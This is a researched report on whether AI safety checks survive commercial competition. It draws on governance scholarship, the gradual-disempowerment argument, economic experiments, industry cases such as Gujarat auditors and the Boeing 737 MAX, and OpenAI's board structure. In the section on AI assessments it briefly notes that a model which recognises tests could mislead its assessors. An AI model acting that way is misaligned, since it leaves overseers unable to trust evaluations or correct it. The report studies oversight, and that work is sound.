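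Pre-release tests could disprove the first half of the dilemma for AI if they revealed most of the serious harms that later appeared in use. The second half would be wrong if a government withdrew a widely used model within days and customers managed without it.

### How a company drifts from its mission

Early on, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to settle who should make decisions, by giving their boards a public purpose and some protection from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that shareholders are the wrong people to protect the boards from.

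The chapter starts from an idea of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who call the tendency of listed companies to drop their social commitments "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers 110 for shares worth 100 and plans to raise profits by cutting safety work. A shareholder who dislikes the plan would give up 50 to prevent it if the decision were hers alone. But her shares have only a one in a thousand chance of deciding the outcome, so she counts the harm as 0.05 and takes the extra 10. Managers who want to keep control know this and cut the safety work before a bidder appears. Even without a bidder, many directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value.

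Anthropic has largely prevented public shareholders from using their votes to take control, since they can never outvote its founders. But the chapter presents "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in a company's future profits, as a greater concern. A developer competes for scarce researchers partly by offering them shares, and it may get its computing power from companies that also invest in it. Both groups can put pressure on the board without a vote. Employees can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did when its board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, and a supplier can offer them jobs.

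The law does little to protect a company's mission from this pressure. In a public benefit corporation, people whom a dangerous product might hurt cannot sue the directors for neglecting the company's purpose. Shareholders with large enough holdings can sue, but they have little reason to object when the company puts profit ahead of its purpose. Courts also rarely overrule careful directors who have no conflict of interest.

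Strine is more hopeful about employees. They know how a product affects customers, and some in technology companies have objected to harmful uses, so he wants boards to make it easier for them to speak up. Both views may be right, because an engineer can warn the board about a dangerous model and still side with her colleagues when the board puts the value of their shares at risk. How employees are paid therefore matters a great deal, and Strine warns that those whose income depends only on sales will treat talk of ethics as mere branding.

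Strine does not expect good boards to be enough, because large investors press companies for quick profits. He compares competition to a football match with a weak referee, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half. He wants companies, at least at first, to pay for the harm their AI causes even when the victim cannot prove carelessness. If the company cannot pay, courts should pursue its parent companies and, in the end, its individual investors. A firm with assets of 150 could not then ignore the risk of doing damage worth 2,000, provided its owners could pay. Strine fears that companies will use political spending to prevent such rules.

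Some companies do keep to their missions. The Harvard chapter cites research suggesting that firms owned by foundations can resist pressure for short-term profit, especially when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the firm's managers. Foundation-owned firms are more common in Europe than in the United States.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that independent guardians can also do harm, according to the abstract on LexBlog. They find only one earlier company, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, in which self-appointed guardians of a mission could overrule investors. In their account, the guardians hurt the investors and achieved the opposite of what they intended. One ice-cream company is weak evidence about AI, but the case suggests that a board independent of investors can still make bad decisions.

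If the theory of drift is right, a company should not be able to repeatedly sacrifice large profits for its mission over the objections of its staff and investors. A board that did this and kept its seats would be strong evidence against the theory.

### When institutions no longer need people

Voters and legislatures can impose rules on companies, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken people's hold over the state itself. They say economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote, shop and protest, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. AI could end that dependence, which would also make voting, shopping and protest less effective. This would happen if companies and governments kept replacing people wherever AI does the job better or more cheaply, even if no AI system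 rebelled.

The argument begins with the economy, where firms produce what people want because people have wages to spend. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI does most work more cheaply, firms that keep human workers, or insist that people check every decision, lose business to firms that don't. Wages then shrink as a share of income, and more of what the economy produces goes to companies and their AI systems. People might still grow richer while losing influence over what gets made. In the worst case, they would have to compete with AI for land and energy and could no longer afford necessities.

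Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their communities, which limited the damage. AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas without human followers, so a harmful idea could survive even if it made people worse off. Ideas could also change too fast for societies to learn which ones to resist. Voters who get their news and advice through AI systems might find it harder to recognise their own interests.

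States have needed people as taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers, which gave governments a reason to educate them and grant them rights. It also meant that soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would threaten most of its budget. If it got 90% from a few AI companies, it could withstand a strike but could not easily ignore a threat by those companies to leave.

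Losing control in one area can weaken it in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did with its own for decades. A remedy for a loss in one area can also cause a loss in another. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they want, but they now depend on the state for that income, while the state no longer needs their taxes.

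Kulveit and colleagues argue, in effect, that people could lose real authority over AI while keeping their formal rights, such as shareholders' ownership of AI companies and voters' power to tax or restrict them. They cite an essay by Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. The example shows that owning the old sources of wealth does not guarantee influence over a new economy. It is weaker evidence about people who own shares in the new economy, and the aristocrats lost power to other people, not to machines.

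The comparison with oil states is also open to question. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive when a state becomes somewhat less dependent on its citizens. The example is not conclusive, because Norway still taxes its citizens and needs their work.

Another objection is that AI could strengthen oversight. Strine suggests it might have detected that American sales of opioid painkillers were growing faster than the illnesses that warranted them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an AI adviser that raised a board's chance of knowing enough from 30% to 80% would leave management at most 20% of the decisions. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further and propose redesigning checks and balances for a society in which some AI systems are centres of power alongside people, states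 and businesses. They limit the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies.

Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this and suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they argue that AI systems can all do what their users ask and still produce a result nobody wants, if competition rewards the users who hand over the most control. A country that accepted slower growth to keep people in charge might fall behind one that didn't. Similarly, the board's adviser helps only if management does not control what the adviser sees. AI is therefore most likely to strengthen oversight where overseers have their own systems and independent access to the facts, and where rivals face the same rules.

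To detect a loss of influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. Legal complexity is a poor measure because laws can grow complicated for many other reasons. A stable labour share would not refute the argument, because the replacement of workers it describes would not yet have happened. The best evidence against the argument would come from a country where AI had taken over much of the work and labour's share had fallen sharply, but voters still won costly restrictions on AI companies and kept them in force.

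## Experiments on shared risk and on paid inspectors

Models of AI races rest on assumptions about how people behave when caution costs money and a disaster would hurt everyone. Researchers can test some of these assumptions by having volunteers play games for real money, changing one rule and comparing the results. Most of the games below simulate climate change, where each country is tempted to let the others pay for everyone's safety. Developers in an AI race face a similar temptation.

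### Paying to prevent a shared disaster

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put people in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had not paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

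Half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one in ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. The groups that failed at 90% narrowly missed the target.

At a 10% risk, failing to reach the target could be a reasonable outcome for the players. A player who paid a fair share of €20 would keep €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, each player would keep €40 nine times out of ten, or €36 on average. That average falls to €20 at a 50% risk and €4 at 90%. The players at 90% therefore had a strong reason to reach the target, but half of the groups still failed. Each player could save money by letting the others make up the difference, and nobody could be sure that the others would.

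A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% may see no reason to pay for a common effort that another developer, which puts the risk at 90%, thinks is essential. Even if both agreed that the risk was high, they might not both pay.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to collect, but nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before it is dangerous. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty on 400 students in groups of ten.

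Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at 10 cents and ten at €1. Every chip paid 5 cents to each of the ten students. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each student lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but they did not have to keep their pledges.

With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the disaster. In ten of those 20 groups, the students knew only that a disaster would lose them between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided it. In another 20 groups, a computer drew the threshold from between 100 and 200 after the students had bought their chips. These groups pledged slightly more than the others but bought only about half of what they had pledged, fewer than 80 chips on average. Sixteen of them bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding disaster. The other four had a chance of 20% or less,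 and all four failed.

The difference comes from what a player gains by buying more chips. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips. The tenth player buys the missing 15 because they cost her €6 and save her from a certain loss of €15. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and the group already has 100 chips. One more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and pays her another 5 cents. If the chip costs €1, she loses 80 cents by buying it. But it is worth 20 cents to each of the ten players, or €2 in all, so the group is worse off whenever someone refuses to buy one.

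A known threshold also makes promises believable, because a player who breaks her promise is likely to bring the disaster on herself. When the threshold is uncertain, each player can hold back while changing the odds of disaster only slightly, and she expects the others to hold back too.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes a second study of 500 students, which varied the width of the uncertain range. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents, after the 5 cents it pays back, and lowers her expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range. Buying it therefore makes sense only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. The paper's theory predicted that groups would cooperate in the first two versions below but not in the other three.

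| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second version had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, while every group in the third version suffered it. The results in the top and bottom rows match the 2012 results and probably come from the same groups, so they do not count as a second confirmation.

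Better knowledge of the danger may therefore do little to increase cooperation until it is quite precise. Some knowledge still helps. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

For AI, these results suggest that more alarming descriptions of a catastrophe are unlikely to produce cooperation by themselves, and that a clear line would do more. Developers and governments can draw one, for example at a certain level of hacking ability, but somebody would have to attach a penalty to crossing it, because there would be no automatic loss like the €15 in the experiments. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. If a country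 loses more from such restrictions than it gains by leaving the work to others, it will want to join once it expects the others to join.

### Inspectors chosen by the factory

Penalties work only if someone reports truthfully who has crossed the line. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried out a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Of 473 factories, about half went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, selected at random, the researchers changed several things together:

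- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees, compared with about 24,000 that the other factories reported paying.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 7% of factories as over the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, compared with 59% in the repeat measurements. Some auditors probably measured nothing, since the usual fee did not cover the cost of sampling and laboratory analysis.

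The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported higher pollution for factories under the new one. This suggests that the incentives changed the firms' behaviour, and that the new arrangement did not simply attract more honest firms.

The factories in the new scheme also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The size of this effect is less certain, because it partly reflects a few very high readings among the other factories. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, and the reductions seem to have come mainly from the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth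 of the factories. If the regulator had never punished anyone, honest reports would probably have reduced pollution much less.

An assessor whom an AI developer selects, pays and can replace is in much the same position as the old Gujarat auditors. A lenient assessor can expect more business, even if the developer never asks for leniency. Embedded evaluators would see far more than visiting ones, but would still depend on the developer if it could choose and dismiss them. A government could instead collect a fee from all developers, assign the assessors itself and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

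Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the changes, so it is hard to say how many of them would be enough. They expected some to fail alone. A central pool, for example, does little good if factories can still choose a friendly auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but it began for all the factories in the scheme at once. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other industries.

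AI assessments are harder to check than pollution audits in at least one respect. Pollution limits are numerical, and a second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later. Many dangers from AI have no agreed measure, and a model that recognises tests could give misleading results to both the assessor and the person who repeats the work. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and random assignment protects an assessor's independence less if she knows she will soon seek other work from the same developer.

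### Experiments and role-playing on AI races

Direct evidence on AI races is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an online experiment in which 338 people played companies racing in pairs. Unsafe choices moved a player forward one and a half times as fast as safe ones and earned more in each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, but the winner could lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of unsafe choices to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90%.

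In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose safety would earn 59 points each. If one of them made a single unsafe choice, she would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of losing it, and could expect about 99 points. If both players were unsafe in every round, each could expect about 7 points.

The experimenters predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The experimenters then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy their rivals. When two players were level, one who had just played safe had almost twice the odds of turning unsafe if her rival had just done so.

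The finding about falling behind, which gave the study its title, is less secure. After a round in which both players chose safety, the player further ahead was less likely to switch to the unsafe choice, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Since these patterns emerged after the predictions had failed, another experiment would need to confirm them. The study also can't show that competition itself makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. The danger fell only on the player who created it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm other people too.

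Role-playing exercises include more of the politics but are weaker evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually played governments and two played technology companies, all trying to develop AI that would transform society. The companies generally raced each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments reacted slowly, and teams often stole each other's AI models or research secrets. The losing side sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

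Unlike the studies of chips, factories and online races, these sessions had no comparison group and did not vary one condition at a time. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the consequences of the players' actions and wrote up the lessons. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. In 25 sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and they may have acted out a race they already expected. The sessions show ways a race could go wrong, but the number of sessions that went wrong is weak evidence of how likely that is.

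### From volunteers to companies and states

Larger stakes do not necessarily make people less cooperative, although a student who loses €15 is under less pressure than a chief executive who may lose billions. Cooperation in the chip game depends on the cost of safety relative to the loss it prevents. The students had a stronger incentive to pay for safety than AI developers do, because the students bore all of the harm themselves.

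Chips also add up, so a generous student could make up for a selfish one, but the caution of other developers cannot make up for one careless developer if that developer can cause a catastrophe alone. Developers, unlike the students, also do not start out equal. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players of Milinski's game began with €20 to €60 and shared the effort unfairly. Developers with small reserves could likewise object to sharing the cost of a delay equally.

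The students in the chip game played for real only once, and anonymously. A few large developers compete again at every release, so they can reward a rival's restraint or retaliate against a broken promise. In theory, this generally favours cooperation. But the online players, who also met repeatedly, tended to copy each other's unsafe choices. They could also see every move their rival made, which developers cannot do.

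Communication helps groups cooperate but does not always prevent free riding. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, although determined free riders ignored the messages. The students facing an uncertain threshold could also talk, but most broke their pledges. Public promises by chief executives are therefore most credible when breaking them would harm the company.

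None of these laboratory games let players sign a contract that a third party would enforce. States can come closer to enforceable agreements by restricting trade with countries that refuse to cooperate or by regulating companies on their territory, but a company has no such power over its rivals. In the Intelligence Rising sessions, cooperation usually occurred only when governments imposed it by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that deception was common even then.

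## What happened to safety checks in other industries under competition

Garages, credit-rating agencies and aircraft makers have competed for decades under rules meant to protect other people. Their history is better evidence than an hour-long laboratory game of what businesses do when a safety check loses them customers. But it is harder to interpret than an experiment, because nobody chose at random which firms would face competition.

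### Car inspections, credit ratings and drug reviews

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions at a fixed price. Garages cannot compete for customers by charging less, but they can attract them by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The test cost $11 or $27, depending on the area, while servicing and repairing one popular model could cost over $2,200 a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

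Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and allowed for the model, age and mileage of the cars and for the neighbourhood. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this reduced failures by a little more than 1%.

Garages choose where to open, so areas with many garages may differ from others in unmeasured ways. Bennett and colleagues do not claim to have proved that competition caused the leniency, but two other findings make it likely. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. The effect was also confined to cars built before the 2001 model year, which mechanics could more easily get through the test by erasing stored fault codes.

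The effect may be small because most New York garages already had competition. In Chile, the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market, and about half of the markets have only one. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found that when another firm entered, the share of older cars that passed the smog check at existing stations rose from 90% to about 95%, so those stations rejected about half as many cars. Air pollution nearby rose by about 20%. The change was largest where a single firm had served the whole market. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms already competed, they found almost no effect.

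Chilean stations also became more lenient about brakes and other safety equipment, but Barahona and colleagues found no sign that accidents increased. They suggest that drivers notice a mechanical problem even if the car passes inspection, and then repair it or drive more carefully. Drivers have much less reason to repair a faulty exhaust, because other people breathe the fumes.

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay for the ratings. Moody's and S&P long dominated the business, until a third agency, Fitch, gained ground. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used Fitch's growth to study how Moody's and S&P responded. The two older agencies' ratings of companies rose, became less correlated with the interest rates investors demanded, and predicted defaults less accurately.

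But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang accounted for such differences between industries in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. The evidence on government debt is also mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, another competitor, gained share. It is plausible that competition corrupts ratings, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Chile's inspections.

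Drug companies can pressure regulators to decide quickly, even though regulators do not compete for customers. Since 1992, companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which promises prompt reviews in return. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts critics' fears that the agency would come to depend on the companies it regulates. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. The agency aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, and average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

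Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. After the agency found errors in their data, they published corrected figures, which KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% (about 13) later received the most serious safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% (about 11) of 226 others. Because these counts are small, a few disputed cases make a large difference.

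Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, corrected what they considered errors in that study's data, allowed for other explanations, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the outcome, but the corrections could still be right.

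Regulators may also hurry without a formal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that almost 19% of drug approvals across several countries fell in December, more than twice the average for other months. Drugs approved in end-of-period rushes like this had more reports of harmful effects. Cohen and colleagues could not measure how much patients gained from getting the drugs earlier, so they do not conclude that the rush was harmful on balance.

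Carpenter and colleagues suggest why deadlines could lower the quality of decisions. Everyone can see at once when an agency misses a deadline, and the penalty follows quickly, but the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. A regulator with a fixed number of days to review an AI model would face the same imbalance.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

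The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) traces the pressure to 2011, when Boeing launched the MAX in response to a fuel-efficient Airbus that was already selling well. Airlines wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if that training proved necessary. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training.

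The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but American law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. These employees often knew more about the aircraft than anyone at the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In an internal survey that year, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

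The FAA lacked important facts about MCAS. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight, but the officials who decided on pilot training did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had formal authority over the certificate, but Boeing had much of the real authority.

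The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, although it knew more crashes were possible. In December 2018, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had already told airlines how pilots should respond if the flight-control software activated wrongly, and Boeing was working on a correction. The second crash, in Ethiopia, came three months after the estimate. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March, after most other aviation authorities had acted.

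The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. MCAS, the software that can push the plane's nose down, now compares two sensors and acts only once each time it is triggered, and pilots must train for it in a simulator. A law of December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA more control over which of their employees act on its behalf, though it still allows this delegation. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a newly built MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The FAA then capped Boeing's production of the aircraft, which cost the company money every month.

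### Cases in which people held back

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated danger. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding.

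Only a few laboratories could do the work at the time. Their scientists knew each other, depended largely on public grants and would have been the first to fall ill if something escaped. They also gave up little money, because the biotechnology industry hardly existed. Genentech, one of its first companies, was founded in 1976. The moratorium lasted less than a year. Officials relaxed the rules as experience suggested that the experiments were safer than people had feared. Collingridge favoured this kind of reversible decision.

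Restraint over human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell in 1996, but nobody has offered credible evidence of a cloned human baby. Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, and many other countries have too. The United States has no federal ban, so law cannot fully explain the restraint. In a 2001 Gallup poll, nearly nine in ten Americans called human cloning morally wrong.

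Few people wanted a cloned child. Infertile couples could use in vitro fertilisation or donated eggs and sperm, and Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, which suggested serious risks for a child. Where demand was stronger, public disapproval did not always prevent experiments. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to resist HIV, although most scientists in his field opposed such experiments. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

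AI Impacts, a research group, has collected cases of "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people did not pursue despite strong incentives. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, lists nuclear energy among the technologies that people have slowed or stopped. Nuclear energy had far larger commercial stakes than cloning or early DNA research. American utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors they had ordered, and regulators authorised no new construction between 1978 and 2012. Public opposition grew after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and stricter rules raised the cost of building.

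But many utilities had cancelled reactor orders before the accident because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, borrowing was expensive, and they could burn coal instead. So it is hard to tell how much utilities gave up for safety. France went on building reactors, so the American slowdown did not depend on an international agreement. The slowdown also led to deaths from coal pollution.

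### How AI compares

| Case | Who faced the harm | When it became visible | Who paid the checker | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | People nearby | Seldom traceable to one test | The driver | Thousands of garages in New York |
| Credit ratings | Investors | When a borrower defaulted | The borrower | A few agencies |
| Drug reviews | Patients | Often years after approval | Taxpayers and drug companies | One regulator in each market |
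| 737 MAX | Passengers and crew | At the first crash | Boeing, for delegated work | Boeing and the FAA |
| Early DNA research | Laboratory workers, perhaps the public | The feared outbreak never came | Mainly public funders | A small scientific field |
| Human cloning | The child and the mother | During pregnancy or soon after birth | No regular checker | Every capable clinic |
| Nuclear power | Workers and people nearby | At once in a large accident | Taxpayers, later mostly utilities | Utilities and regulators in one country |

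Customers' concern for their own safety gives companies a reason to be careful, but it did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes, which killed airline passengers and cost Boeing around $20 billion. A large potential loss does not make a company careful if its managers think a disaster is unlikely. AI can also harm people who are not customers, as exhaust fumes do, and developers have less reason to prevent that harm. A catastrophe could hurt the developers too, much as an escaped microbe would have endangered the scientists working with it.

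An air crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders, and international rules require an investigation. Harm from AI could be spread over many users or look like ordinary human error. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can record what it does, which should make some failures easier to trace than exhaust emissions, though outsiders benefit only if the developer keeps the records and gives them access.

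AI developers largely test their own models or choose the outsiders who do. This is closer to Boeing's arrangement than to the one that made auditors more honest in Gujarat. The Chilean results also suggest that it is risky to let developers choose among competing assessors. Barahona and colleagues recommend a single inspection firm for each market or, failing that, assigning each driver to a station. A single AI assessor could not lose business to a more lenient rival, but it might be slow or too close to the developers, and nobody could compare its work with another assessor's.

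There are far fewer frontier AI developers than garages in New York, which should make agreement easier. But they work in rival countries, and AI has stronger demand than cloning did and larger commercial stakes than DNA research had in 1974. During a delay of a few months, customers could use the models already on sale. A delay of several years would be harder to sustain, because each developer could expect growing rewards for breaking the agreement, and models published for download could help new competitors catch up.

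We cannot estimate from these cases how often safety checks hold. The MAX drew a congressional inquiry because it crashed, and a manufacturer that delays an aircraft to fix its software draws none. Asilomar is famous because scientists publicly restrained themselves, and Grace was looking for examples of restraint. The statistical studies include ordinary decisions too, but researchers chose industries where they had reason to suspect a problem. A fairer sample would consist of decisions in which a safety check threatened to cost a company money, selected before anyone knew how they turned out.

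## OpenAI and Anthropic: who governs the companies

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed the rules on who can overrule their managers. At either company, these rules can delay a dangerous model only if someone has the authority to block it, learns of the danger in time, and can enforce that decision when management objects.

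### How OpenAI's board lost

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a company that could pay investors a limited profit. Its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. On paper, this gave them more freedom than most company boards to put safety before money. Altman had helped design this arrangement so that OpenAI could build powerful AI without giving in to commercial pressure.

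When the directors dismissed Altman, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, a serious complaint because a board gets much of its information from the chief executive. But the dismissal threatened a company worth more than $80 billion. Microsoft, the main investor, pressed for Altman's return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees, who held valuable stakes in the company. The Harvard Law Review's chapter on amoral drift calls such groups "superstakeholders", who can put pressure on a board without having a vote. The directors had the formal authority to choose the chief executive, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff.

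The employees may have had motives besides money. Many may have trusted Altman more than they trusted the directors, who had explained so little. Both loyalty and self-interest gave employees a reason to support him, so the episode cannot show which mattered more.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that an independent review later found the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The crisis is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous model. Directors who could point to alarming test results might keep more staff on their side, especially those who had run the tests. The crisis is better evidence that a board can have the right to make a decision but be unable to enforce it.

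Staff who disagree with management can also leave, but leaving does not by itself stop what the company is doing. Jan Leike, a safety leader at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged that the company had more to do, and Leike went to work for Anthropic.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only 26% of the company, but under an agreement with California's attorney general it can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also demand changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

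This right to halt a release should be easier to use than the right to dismiss a chief executive. The committee can hold back one model without removing Altman, so employees and investors would lose less and have less reason to revolt.

The committee does not make the ordinary decisions, though. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the advisory group wants two more months of tests and Altman refuses, the committee can impose the delay, provided it hears about the disagreement before the launch. If it hears afterwards, customers are already using the model and the decision is harder to reverse. The committee's ability to delay a launch therefore depends heavily on whether the advisory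 group can bring it a disagreement without going through Altman.

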